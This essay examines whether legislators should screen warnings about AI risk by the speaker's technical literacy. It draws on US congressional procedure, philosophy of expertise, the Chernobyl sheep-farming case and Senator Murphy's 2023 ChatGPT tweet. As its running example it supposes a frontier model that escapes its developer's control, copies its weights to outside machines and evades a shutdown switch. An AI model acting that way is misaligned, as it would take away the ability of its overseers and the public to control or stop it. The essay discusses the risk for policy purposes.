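# Should technical literacy determine whose warnings about AI risk legislators take seriously?

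## What it means to screen AI warnings by technical literacy

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), technical literacy means knowing how engineers build the technology and how it works, well enough to describe it correctly in specialists' terms. A warning is a claim that a technology will or may cause harm, usually with a call for action. Legislators hear warnings about AI from researchers, company executives, campaigners and parents, some of whom would fail a test of technical literacy, as would many legislators. Gatekeeping by expertise means deciding whether to hear a warning based on the speaker's technical literacy rather than the warning's content.

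Legislators need some way to filter warnings about AI because they have little time and few means of checking them. When the US Congress returned from recess in September 2026, it faced urgent warnings that AI could slip out of human control, and members agreed on little about how to respond, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). Few members could assess such warnings from their own training. The Congressional Research Service (2025), in *Membership of the 119th Congress*, counted ten engineers, two physicists and two chemists among some 540 members. Members usually come from law, business or public service.

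Members of Congress rely on overstretched staff. In *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, Noveck (2025) told a House subcommittee that Americans send Congress more than 81 million communications a year, while committee staffs are about 40 percent smaller than in 1980. In the survey for *State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024), 81 percent of senior staff who responded felt overwhelmed by their jobs, though only 138 of some 2,700 invited staff took part. In an earlier round, reported by the Benton Institute in *These frightening new survey results describe a Congress in crisis*, 6 percent of respondents were very satisfied that members had enough time and resources to understand policy.

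Legislative staff can get very vague instructions on AI. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, gave a typical request in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*: "Hey, my boss wants to do something on AI." Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in the 1990s, and briefings sponsored by AI companies now fill much of the gap. A staffer will save a great deal of time by listening only to people who know how AI systems work. How much the staffer misses depends on how much of a warning can be assessed with technical knowledge alone.

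### Four claims inside one warning

That September, members were hearing warnings like this one: a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI systems, may escape its developer's control and do grave damage, so Congress should require every such model to have an off switch. This warning contains four claims, and a person can be right about some and wrong about others.

The claim about how the system works is that the model can act on computers without a person approving each step, and could copy itself to machines that its developer does not run. Technical literacy is directly relevant to this claim, because an engineer can find out what permissions the model has, where its weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model) are stored, and what it would take to move them.

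The likelihood of the escape depends partly on the same facts. It also depends on how carefully customers set the model up, whether rivalry leads companies to cut corners, and what thieves and hostile governments attempt. An engineer may have no special knowledge of these other factors. In Congress, the argument over likelihood has been imprecise. Roll Call reported in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) that House Speaker Mike Johnson called the industry's fears of human extinction overstated and President Trump called the issue a "hoax". Neither statement gives a probability, and it is hard to say what evidence would prove either man wrong.

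How bad the harm would be depends on what the escaped model can reach. The people who run a power grid or a hospital pharmacy know more about that than the model's developer does. Whether a small chance of very many deaths should take priority over a near-certain but smaller harm is also a question of values. Voters elect legislators to make such judgments, and technical training doesn't supply the answer.

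Technical literacy can settle only a small part of the dispute over AI legislation. Roll Call reported that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had a bill that would require powerful models to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models for risks that include loss of control. Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but still thought regulation should start with the industry. Johnson opposed a moratorium, arguing that the United States would lose its edge to China. An engineer can point out, for instance, that a developer who has published a model's weights cannot switch off other people's copies. But engineering knowledge does not determine which department should hold these powers or how much a lead over China is worth.

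An expert who corrects the description of the system has therefore not yet answered the warning. Sometimes the mistake does undermine the rest of the warning. If the model has no route to any outside machine, for example, the escape is very unlikely and there is little reason for the off switch. In other cases, the speaker got a detail wrong that the other claims didn't depend on. A legislator who watches an expert correct someone needs to ask which of the remaining claims depended on the error.

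### Three tests, and two ways to use them

Some people demand technical literacy of lawmakers themselves, not just of those who warn them about AI. For *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026) spoke to more than two dozen members of Congress and governors who said they had never or rarely used AI. An unnamed House Democrat found this absurd and wanted everyone who oversees AI to use it regularly. Senator Tim Kaine said he had read a lot about AI and did not need to use it to legislate on it, and Representative Frank Pallone said nobody has to take heroin to know that it needs regulation.

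Both sides of that exchange were arguing about use, which is a poor measure of literacy. Someone can talk to a chatbot every day without knowing how it learned to answer. A staffer to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's reply into the public record of the annual defense bill with the time stamp still attached, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Representative Don Beyer, who went back to school for a master's degree in machine learning, comes much closer to the kind of literacy that matters here.

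Gatekeeping by expertise means judging a warning by the technical literacy of the person who gives it. Even a legislator with no technical training can do this, usually by looking at credentials or listening for the right vocabulary. When a lawmaker gives the warning, the lawmaker's own literacy is also being tested, as when AI experts corrected Senator Chris Murphy over a 2023 post about ChatGPT.

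A claim's accuracy is separate from the technical literacy of anyone involved. Suppose a witness tells a committee that once the "program" leaks, the company can never get it back. A specialist would say "weights" but would agree with the witness. An engineer who uses every term correctly can still be wrong about whether a safeguard will hold. Literacy is evidence of accuracy, though it is better evidence for some claims than for others, and a legislator who can check the claim directly needs that evidence less.

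Checking claims at scale is difficult, but some legislatures sort what people send in by its content. Brazil's Senate invites citizens to submit questions for committee witnesses, and staff group them by topic and pass the most relevant to the chair. Noveck reports 69,000 questions across 440 hearings in 2024. She argues that the public supplies usable knowledge when officials ask for something specific, such as which provision of a bill affects a community and how. Noveck advocates such schemes and built one for the US Patent Office, so she is not a neutral judge of them. Brazil's example still shows that staff can sort a very large number of submissions without first ranking the people who sent them.

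Whichever test a legislator uses, they must also decide how to treat speakers who fail it. Under a strict gate, the legislator ignores them. Under a discount, the legislator believes them less. Suppose, for illustration, that a legislator starts out thinking a warning has a 5 percent chance of being true, and that a well-informed speaker would give the warning 80 percent of the time if it were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false. Hearing it from this speaker multiplies the odds by four and raises the estimate to about 17 percent. For a poorly informed speaker, the figures might be 60 and 40 percent. Hearing the warning from this speaker would then raise the odds by half and the estimate to about 7 percent under a discount, while under a strict gate the estimate would stay at 5 percent.

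The difference is small for a single speaker but grows with the number of speakers. Five poorly informed speakers who reached the same view independently would raise the estimate to about 29 percent, well above where the one well-informed speaker took it. If all five had read the same article, they would count for little more than one. A legislator who screens out speakers without technical literacy learns nothing from any of them. Screening makes sense as a way of weighing evidence only if people without technical literacy are just as likely to give a warning when it is false as when it is true. It may still make sense as a way of saving time.

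### From the hearing room to a vote

If Congress screens warnings by technical literacy, it does so when committees choose whom to invite to testify. Committees are panels of members from both parties that handle particular subjects, each with a chair from the majority party. Their hearings are the main formal way Congress hears from outsiders, who can testify only if invited. Staff identify possible witnesses and often interview them first, according to *Senate Committee Hearings* (Congressional Research Service, 2026). They consider officials, academics, business people, interest groups and private citizens. Committees generally seek a range of views but may invite only witnesses who share the same view.

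The minority party has some protection in the House, where its members can insist on at least one day of witnesses they choose. They rarely invoke this right formally, because the majority usually agrees to invite some of their witnesses. The committee remains "the sole judge" of which testimony is pertinent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025). Some committees have given the minority a third of the witness slots, and others have given it one place on each panel, according to a guide from the House Rules Committee Democrats (2011).

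Witnesses do not need technical training to be invited in any of these accounts. Staff use their judgment to screen them, and they consider more than what a witness knows. Under a Senate checklist from the Congressional Research Service (2009), staff write the chair a memo on the hearing's scope, expected outcome, possible witnesses and "political considerations". They also prepare briefing books and draft questions for members. Witnesses submit written testimony in advance and summarize it aloud, and each member then has five minutes to question each witness.

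The House also has a rule that helps members discount testimony without barring witnesses with thin résumés from speaking. Nongovernmental witnesses must file a résumé and disclose federal grants and contracts so that members can take their education, experience and funding into account, according to *Hearings in the House of Representatives*, a Congressional Research Service guide last updated in 2006.

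Few warnings that reach a hearing lead to a law, and the reasons often have nothing to do with the witness. The chair decides which bills the committee takes up, and the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) notes that a bill can advance without a hearing. The key formal step is the markup, a meeting where committee members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. Many bills that get this far never come up on the floor. In the House, majority leaders largely control the schedule, and most bills that reach a vote do so under a fast procedure that requires two-thirds support, limits debate to 40 minutes, and allows no amendments. In the Senate, ending debate usually takes a three-fifths vote. Both chambers must then pass identical text, and the president can veto it.

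AI bills met most of these obstacles in September 2026, and in Roll Call's account, none of the difficulties arose because a witness used the wrong word. Senator John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, told reporters that he did not see a solution ready for a vote, and pointed to the tight calendar and other priorities. The bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, which would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, lost support because it would also have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Trump opposed any new restrictions.

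### What legislators do, and whether the law is any good

Legislative engagement means the observable actions legislators take on an issue, such as opening briefings, holding hearings, sponsoring bills and voting. These actions are easy to count. State lawmakers introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 145, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. As of August 3, 2026, a selective tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed one enacted federal measure, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. The act deals with intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones.

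Policy quality is harder to measure. It depends on how far a measure rests on true premises, fits the harm it addresses, covers the people affected, comes in time, and survives legal challenge. A kill-switch law would rest on a true premise if developers really can shut their models down. It would fit the danger of a model acting on its own, but would do little about a customer who uses an obedient model to commit fraud. Its coverage would depend on whether it reached copies that other firms run. It would come in time if it took effect before models could evade a shutdown, and legislators would have to draft it to withstand a court challenge. These aims can conflict, because a bill that Congress rushes to pass in time gets less scrutiny on everything else.

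A committee can score high on engagement and still do poor work. Hearings sometimes serve mainly to send a political message, and a legislature can pass many bad laws. Low engagement can even be the better outcome if a poor bill dies as a result. Goldschmidt similarly objects to judging Congress by the number of bills it passes or the days it sits. She prefers to ask senior staff how well the institution works, though that is her own organization's method.

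People often merge two questions about expertise. One is whether legislators engage differently with a technology after an expert publicly says that a lawmaker has described it wrongly. The other is whether screening speakers by expertise leads to better policy. If a senator dropped the subject of AI after an embarrassing correction, that would be evidence on the first question but would leave the second open, because the bill the senator never wrote might have been good or bad.

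Four kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Philosophical argument can test the reasoning, for example whether an engineer's knowledge of a system means that others should defer to the engineer on its dangers, but it cannot establish how often engineers are right. Past cases, such as the disputes over genetic engineering in the 1970s and over internet law in the 1990s, show how warnings were handled, including who got a hearing, what they got wrong, and what became of the warning. But historians choose which cases to study, and nobody can rerun one with different witnesses. Experiments can show what moves legislators, because a researcher who sends different messages to randomly chosen offices can attribute a difference in response to the message. They usually measure engagement, often in a modest form such as opening an email. Forecasting records show who was right, at least about likelihood,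 by comparing dated predictions with events. They help less with the gravest warnings about AI, because the predicted event has not happened and waiting to see whether it does may mean waiting too long.

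## Arguments for and against trusting the technically literate

A legislator who cannot tell whether a frontier model could copy itself to another computer still has to decide whom to believe about it. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably trust one expert over another when the two disagree. He defines an expert as someone who holds many more true beliefs about a subject than most people do and has the skill to find true answers to new questions about it. The case for deference is that, if such people exist, a legislator who follows them on their own subject will be right more often than one who follows a voter picked at random. But a novice sees only a person's reputation, and some people are reputed to be experts without having the knowledge.

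### What a novice can go on

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice could use to judge between experts. One is how the experts argue. A novice cannot check most of what they say, but if one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Quick and fluent answers are a much weaker sign, since coaching can produce them. Another kind of evidence is the judgment of other experts, including the credentials they confer. A legislator who judges literacy by vocabulary and credentials relies mostly on these two kinds.

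A novice can also count how many experts agree, though the count can mislead. Suppose expert X believes that a warning is true, and then expert Y agrees. Y's agreement multiplies the odds that the warning is true by this ratio:

P(Y agrees, given that X believes it and it is true) ÷ P(Y agrees, given that X believes it and it is false)

If a second expert would agree with the first 80 percent of the time whether the first was right or wrong, the second expert's agreement adds no evidence. Nor would the agreement of a hundred such experts. The second expert adds evidence only if they would sometimes have caught the first's mistake, for instance by running a separate experiment or testing the first's reasons. A statement signed by hundreds of AI researchers is therefore strong evidence only if a good number of them would have refused to sign had it been false.

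An expert's interests matter too, and a novice can often find out about them. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap gives a reader who knows nothing about oncology a reason to check who paid for a study. It doesn't prove that the companies' studies were wrong, since companies may have funded studies of the more promising drugs.

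Many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that sell them. A company may play down a danger to avoid regulation, or stress it to make its product look powerful or to win rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. Pushing for such rules is a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Researchers outside the companies may depend on grants that are easier to get when the danger looks large. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is especially hard for outsiders to detect, because the experts they would ask about it share it. Lay speakers can have conflicts of interest too, but technical literacy does not protect against them, and in AI the technically literate often have them.

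Goldman thinks the best evidence may be an expert's track record. Some claims that only specialists can judge today will be easy for anyone to check later. Few people can now say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day will know. Someone who keeps getting such claims right must know something, even if the novice never learns what it is. An AI engineer can build such a record by predicting whether models will pass particular tests by particular dates. It is much less clear that this record would show the engineer's forecasts of catastrophe to be reliable.

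A legislator who screens by technical literacy is therefore using the more superficial part of Goldman's list and leaving out interests and track record.

### Honesty and accountability

Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, proposes a fuller test of whom to trust on scientific questions, based on a speaker's expertise, honesty, and accountability to other inquirers. She aims to show that citizens with a high school education and web access can apply it, so that policy can follow the science and stay democratic.

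She ranks expertise on a ladder of eight rungs, from laypeople to the leaders of a field. Science graduates and people with professional degrees in distant specialties are one rung above laypeople, and scientists with doctorates in other fields are one rung higher. Trust should rise most steeply near the top, among people who publish research on the question. Someone who knows only the vocabulary of AI would be low on this ladder.

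Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, faked data, quotations out of context and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. Signs of unaccountability include refusing to share data, taking a claim to the press before showing it to other experts, and repeating a claim after someone has refuted it. Anderson illustrates the last sign with an evolution denier who says there are no transitional fossils. A paleontologist lists a series of them leading to the modern whale, and the denier repeats the claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can see that the denier has not replied to the paleontologist. Similarly, a legislator can notice when a company witness keeps promising that the firm can switch its model off after another witness has pointed out that the firm published the weights.

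Anderson tests her criteria on climate change, where they work well. An ordinary web search quickly turns up a survey in which 97 percent of climatologists who actively published on climate change agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. It also turns up a petition of dissenters with 31,072 signatures, only about 1,400 of them from people claiming a doctorate in a climate-related subject. But climate experts had already reached a consensus, while experts on AI are still divided over how likely a catastrophe is. Before a consensus exists, Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment. That is sound advice about belief, but it gives a legislator little help with a vote, because passing no law is also a decision.

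Her criteria may also disadvantage some honest speakers. An employee bound by a confidentiality agreement cannot share data or submit a paper to a journal, and may be able to take a warning only to the press or Congress.

Some of the evidence Anderson reports gives reason to doubt that legislators will apply such tests evenly. Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people the photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed climate authors. When an author said that global warming posed a high risk, 89 percent of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values agreed that the author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, compared with 23 percent of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When the same authors, with the same credentials, said the risk was low, 51 percent of the first group and 86 percent of the second agreed. If legislators are like these participants,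 they will often recognize as experts the people whose conclusions they already favor, instead of judging speakers without regard to content.

Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices, and that their judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices. If so, legislators have a reason not to defer to engineers on how likely a disaster is, though they can still ask them factual questions, such as where a model's weights are stored.

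### Experts outside their own field

The chemist Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes and then told the public that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Nathan Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses Pauling as his leading example of an expert who passes judgment in a field where he lacks competence. Ballantyne's argument supports deferring to specialists over confident outsiders, but only on questions within the specialists' own field.

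Ballantyne says that expertise in a field requires enough of the relevant evidence and enough skill to interpret it. Many questions, which he calls hybridized questions, require evidence or skills from several fields. Explaining what killed the dinosaurs, for example, takes paleontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Whether AI will put millions of people out of work is also a hybridized question. A machine learning engineer can say what a model does on a test, but economists and managers know more about what firms will do with it. An engineer who recognizes this has reason to be less confident, unless the other fields have nothing relevant to add, the engineer's own evidence settles the matter, or the engineer's skills transfer to those fields.

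Ballantyne thinks these defenses seldom succeed, and he draws on psychology to assess the last one. In a 1941 experiment, schoolboys shot BB guns at an underwater target. Those who had first heard an explanation of how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth. The two tasks were very similar, and skills often fail to carry over when the task or setting changes more. Children in Brazil who could work out prices while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems on paper at school. Professional historians are better at applying their skills to unfamiliar material. Historians of other periods and places outperformed high school students when asked to explain a battle of the American Revolution from conflicting documents, though specialists in American history did better still. By analogy, an AI engineer's judgment may carry over fairly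 well to computer security and rather badly to labor markets or child development.

A defender of deference can reply that if the engineer should be modest about the labor market, a speaker who knows neither engineering nor economics should be modest about both. Ballantyne sets laypeople aside in this essay, but the point holds for speakers who have only opinions. Someone may instead have evidence that neither field has collected, such as a payroll clerk who has watched an AI system take over half of an office's work, and the point doesn't apply to them.

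Ballantyne's critics object that he draws the lines too tightly. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that experts can justify trespassing more often than most philosophers have recognized, provided they have a good sense of how and to whom to defer. Noahpinion, in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, asks who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. That question is open for AI risk, since machine learning researchers, security specialists, economists and philosophers could each claim at least part of the subject. Ballantyne's own remedy is to work with colleagues from the other fields, which for a committee would mean hearing from a mixed panel of witnesses.

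### Questions that experts cannot settle

Even a panel with every relevant specialist could not answer some of the questions legislators ask. The nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972), in *Science and Trans-Science*, called such questions trans-scientific. They are questions of fact that people can state in scientific language but science cannot answer.

Weinberg's first example was low-level radiation. A dose of 30 roentgens of X-rays doubles the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly limit regulators then set for groups of people, would raise the rate by half a percent. Researchers would need about eight billion mice to confirm this directly with 95 percent confidence.

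His second example was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers estimate it by tracing the ways an accident could unfold and combining the known failure rates of the parts. They might arrive at one accident in ten million reactor-years. But they cannot prove they have thought of every way the reactor could fail, and they would have to run something like 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years to measure the rate directly.

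Estimating the chance that a frontier model will escape and do grave damage raises the same problem. Engineers can test a model's abilities and the safeguards around it one at a time, but they cannot show that their list of possible failures is complete. They also have less time than reactor engineers to learn from experience with any one design, because new models keep replacing old ones. A technically literate witness who gives a figure for this risk is offering an opinion rather than a measurement, though it may be a better opinion than other people's.

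Weinberg still saw a role for experts. He thought public debate on strictly scientific questions only caused confusion. Everyone who understood a boiling water reactor agreed that if all the safety rods failed just as the turbine tripped, there would be a catastrophe unless some further countermeasure was in place. But well-qualified experts disagreed about whether all the rods could ever fail together, which was a trans-scientific question. Weinberg wanted scientists to say where the science stopped, and he noted that they were often reluctant to. On trans-scientific questions, a witness's candor matters at least as much as competence, but a literacy test measures only competence. Weinberg thought cross-examination was a good way to test candor.

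*Science and Trans-Science*, a letter to the journal that had published Weinberg's article, objected that he had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions that it cannot answer yet. Better tests may eventually show how often a given AI safeguard fails, so a legislator has reason to fund them and to ask again, but no test will show how much risk is acceptable.

### What the sheep farmers knew

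In May 1986, rain brought radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident down on the hills of Cumbria, in northwest England. Officials at first dismissed any effect. On June 20 they banned the movement and slaughter of sheep, and scientists said the ban would last about three weeks. Nisbet writes in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* that restrictions on sheep from the affected uplands remained for 26 years.

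Brian Wynne, in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), interviewed the farmers and traced the error to the scientists' reliance on studies of alkaline clay soils, which keep plants from absorbing caesium. The hills have acid, peaty soil, where caesium stays available to roots, so the grass kept taking it up and the sheep kept eating it. The scientists advised farmers to hold on to their lambs until the levels fell, and those who did missed the deadline for compensation.

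The farmers didn't know the soil chemistry either, but they did know about sheep. When scientists fenced some in on small plots to test whether spreading a mineral on the ground would reduce contamination, the farmers warned that animals used to roaming the open hills would lose condition and spoil the experiment. The scientists ignored them and later quietly abandoned the work for the reason the farmers had given. Officials also advised keeping lambs on the cleaner grass in the valleys, but every farmer knew there was very little of it.

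Many farmers also suspected that some of the contamination had come from Sellafield, the nearby nuclear complex where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Scientists told them that the mix of caesium isotopes pointed to Chernobyl. Officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl, and that the rest came from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers' reasoning was partly good and partly bad. One pointed out that steam from Sellafield's cooling towers hit the hills just where the radiation was highest, and others believed in a deliberate cover-up. A physicist could have corrected the farmer about the steam, but a listener who dismissed the farmers' suspicion because of that mistake would have rejected a claim that was partly right.

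Wynne's interviews show that laypeople can know things that experts miss, but they don't show how often. Times Higher Education's *Woolly thinking in the field*, a skeptical review of a book that includes the Cumbrian study, noted that local people in the book's cases had great difficulty understanding the science and rarely knew where to find reliable information. The Cumbrian case can also be read as one in which officials deferred to the wrong specialists. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known the caesium would persist and had told the government so, but that people with a background in physics dominated the official advice.

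The philosopher Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) adds a moral objection to turning away speakers who lack technical literacy. Fricker uses the term testimonial injustice for cases where a hearer believes someone less than they deserve because of a prejudice about the kind of person they are. This wrongs the speaker and deprives the hearer of what the speaker knew. A literacy test need not be unjust in this sense. If poor command of the technology makes a claim less reliable, giving it less weight is good judgment, and an honest error about someone's reliability is not an injustice on Fricker's account. The charge applies when a legislator treats an accent or a job title as a sign of ignorance. A critic who accused a committee of testimonial injustice would need to show that it acted out of prejudice, not just that it preferred engineers.

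### Two kinds of expertise

Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, look for a position between leaving technical decisions to certified scientists and opening them to everyone. They accept that people without credentials can have real expertise, as the farmers did. But they reject the phrase "lay expertise" because it suggests that anyone might have it. They instead use the term "experience-based experts" for small groups of people who have specialist knowledge but no certificates.

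They then separate contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently without being able to do it. Someone who trains frontier models has contributory expertise. A committee staffer who has spent years questioning such people may have interactional expertise, and could follow a technical dispute, spot an evasion and explain the matter to members. The hill farmers had contributory expertise in hill farming, one of the two fields the experiment needed.

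On this view, many people who would pass a literacy test lose their special standing, because Collins and Evans count scientists who speak outside their specialty as ordinary citizens. They also observe that scientists at some distance from a dispute tend to be more certain about it than those in the middle of it, because the more distant scientists hear a simplified version. A programmer who reads about AI safety may be surer than the people who research it, and will still sound more expert than a farmer or a nurse. Collins and Evans give all citizens a say, but through their political rights, not through any claim to expertise.

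The scheme has its own weak points. Commentators told Collins and Evans that nobody can say who the real experts were until a controversy is over. They answered that politicians have to choose before then, because politics moves faster than scientific agreement. Someone must therefore identify the experts early, but they may identify the wrong ones. Collins and Evans also acknowledge that their defense of scientists' authority over specialized questions is a preference, not something they can prove: "this is the kind of society we like." A reader who doesn't share that preference has no further reason to accept scientists' authority.

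I find the most serious problem for AI in the line between technical and political questions.

 

Deciding which questions are technical is partly political. Anderson points out that value judgments can play a legitimate part in building and assessing theories, especially in applied science, and that scientists have no special expertise in them. When a company calls a model safe because it misbehaved in only 3 percent of tests, engineers can count the failures, but deciding that 3 percent is good enough is a value judgment.

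### The right to be heard

Some people think citizens should be heard whether or not they improve the decision. Weinberg held that issues where science and politics meet affect everyone, so everyone has, in some sense, a right to be heard. He quoted the saying that the person whose shoe pinches can tell the shoemaker something. In *Politics and Expertise* (2021), the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk proposes a science court in which experts argue opposing positions before a jury of citizens.

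Weinberg thought openness also had practical benefits. American reactors had many layers of safety systems, while Soviet pressurized water reactors had until recently lacked containment shells because Soviet engineers did not consider a severe accident credible. He attributed some of the difference to public debate in the United States. The comparison is only suggestive, because the United States also had an influential expert committee on reactor safety, and Weinberg could not tell how far the American debate had influenced the Soviet engineers when they later changed their minds.

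The strongest reply is that citizens can have a right to be heard without having a right to be believed. They also have an interest in laws that work, and a legislature that acts on a false alarm can hurt the people who raised it. Anderson's argument supports this reply, because citizens can keep control of policy by judging whom to trust, without judging the science themselves. A hearing may also be an empty gesture. Trout (2013), in *Democracy and scientific expertise*, observes that governments often aim to create a feeling of legitimacy rather than accurate belief.

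This reply supports a discount but not a strict gate, unless listening costs too much.

### What a screen costs

How heavily legislators should rely on technical literacy depends on a few quantities, which an example with invented numbers can show. Suppose that a committee receives 100 warnings, 10 of them well founded, but hears only those from technically literate speakers. If this screen lets through 60 percent of the well-founded warnings and 20 percent of the unfounded ones, the committee hears 24 warnings, 6 of them well founded. It misses 4 well-founded warnings and avoids 72 false alarms.

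The screen raises the share of good warnings among those the committee hears from 10 to 25 percent, but it also excludes 4 good warnings. Since it spares the committee 72 false alarms, it is worthwhile only if missing a good warning does less than 18 times as much harm as hearing a false one.

Suppose that literate speakers often have interests of their own, and that 50 percent of unfounded warnings get through. The screen still misses 4 good warnings but removes only 45 false alarms, and the threshold falls to 11.25. Choosing speakers by lottery would give a threshold of 9, so this screen is only slightly better than random selection.

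In general, let *p* be the share of warnings that are well founded, *s* the share of well-founded warnings that pass, and *f* the share of unfounded warnings that pass. Let *M* be the cost of missing a well-founded warning and *F* the cost of hearing a false one. The screen beats hearing everyone when:

*M* / *F* < (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) / [*p*(1 − *s*)]

The threshold depends heavily on how common well-founded warnings are. With the original pass rates, it is 198 if one warning in 100 is well founded and about 4.7 if 30 in 100 are. Two legislators who agree about engineers can therefore still disagree about screening if one thinks nearly all AI warnings are hype and the other thinks many are sound.

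*M* is also smaller than the harm in the warning, because it is that harm multiplied by the chance that a hearing would lead Congress to prevent it, and few hearings lead to a law. For warnings of mass death, *M* may still be enormous. But the same reasoning would oblige a committee to hear everyone who predicts a catastrophe on any subject, and it may then have too little time with each witness to learn anything. *F* can be large too, if a false alarm produces a bad law and doesn't just waste the committee's time.

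A committee can also have staff check each warning briefly before deciding whether to give it a full hearing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that hearing a false warning counts as a loss of 1 and each check as a loss of 0.25, and that the check lets through 90 percent of well-founded warnings and 10 percent of unfounded ones. The table gives the total loss under each policy for the original 100 warnings.

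| Policy | Total cost | If *M* = 5 | If *M* = 20 | If *M* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hear everyone in full | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Screen by literacy | 18 + 4*M* | 38 | 98 | 418 |
| Screen by literacy, then check | 7.8 + 4.6*M* | 30.8 | 99.8 | 467.8 |
| Check every claim | 34 + *M* | 39 | 54 | 134 |

When a missed warning does little harm, the best of these policies is to screen speakers and then check the claims of those who pass. Once a missed warning does more than about 7 times as much harm as a false alarm, it is better to check everyone's claims. Above 56 times, it is better to hear everyone in full, because even a good check misses one well-founded warning in ten.

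These results depend on the check being easy and accurate, which it will not be if the staff cannot understand the claims or if nobody can yet answer the question. A committee would also struggle to tell how well its screen was working. It can look back at the warnings it heard and see which were unfounded, but it will rarely learn whether the ones it turned away were well founded.

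## When experts publicly correct lawmakers

On March 26, 2023, Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote on Twitter that ChatGPT had "taught itself to do advanced chemistry." He said the skill "wasn't built into the model" and that nobody had programmed the chatbot to learn it. It had "decided to teach itself," he wrote, and had then shared its knowledge with anyone who asked. He ended with a warning: "Something is coming. We aren't ready."

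AI researchers soon replied. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Murphy that his description was "dangerously misinformed" and that "every sentence is incorrect." Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, asked him not to spread misinformation. According to Gizmodo (2023), she wrote that countering the hype was hard enough without politicians joining in. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had advised the Biden White House on AI, told VentureBeat that Murphy's comments were "perpetuating fear-mongering" and distracting people from the real problems with AI.

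Murphy replied a few hours later that it was "easy and fun to terminology shame policymakers on tech," meaning to ridicule them for not using the industry's terms. He said he had been using shorthand, knew AI does not learn the way a person does, and was not predicting that AI would go rogue and destroy humanity. His premise was that handing so many human functions to AI could be disastrous, and that the country was not having a useful conversation about it. He also accused his critics of trying to "bully policymakers away from regulating new technology."

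That accusation was wrong about several of the most prominent critics. Mitchell (2023), in *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News*, called it "strange and ironic," because she and many other critics strongly favored the transparency and accountability that Murphy wanted from technology companies. Venkatasubramanian had helped develop the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington who also criticized the post, wanted regulation of data collection, automated decisions and synthetic text.

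Ridicule can still discourage people unintentionally. Mitchell's reply got more likes than anything else she had posted, and she later wished she had worded it more politely. Another legislator who came across the exchange would have seen experts mocking a colleague and might not have known that the experts wanted more regulation.

### Which parts of the post were wrong

OpenAI made the model behind ChatGPT by using software to adjust its weights, over an enormous amount of text, until it became good at predicting the next token (a word or part of one). It could answer questions about chemistry because the text included a lot of chemistry. It did not choose the subject or set out to study it, so if "taught itself" means doing that, Murphy's first sentence was false. But researchers call this process machine learning, and call it self-supervised when the correct answers come from the text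 itself, so his wording was closer to theirs than the people correcting him implied.

Murphy's second sentence, that the skill wasn't built in, could be right or wrong depending on what he meant by "built in". Mitchell thought it was wrong because the training data contained chemistry, but it would be right if Murphy meant that no engineer had written rules of chemistry into the program. His third sentence, that nobody had programmed the chatbot to learn chemistry, was loosely right for the same reason. VICE's *For the Love of God, AI Chatbots Can't 'Decide' to Do Anything* called virtually every word of the post wrong, but accepted that developers do not train such models specifically for every task.

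The fourth sentence of Murphy's tweet was the worst. ChatGPT had no intentions and decided nothing, as Mitchell told The Daily Beast for *This Tweet Is Proof Lawmakers Aren't Ready for the AI Boom*. Bender pointed out that OpenAI, not ChatGPT, had made the model's knowledge available by giving it an interface for answering the public's questions. Murphy had attributed a company's decision to a machine, and a legislator who does that may overlook whom to hold accountable.

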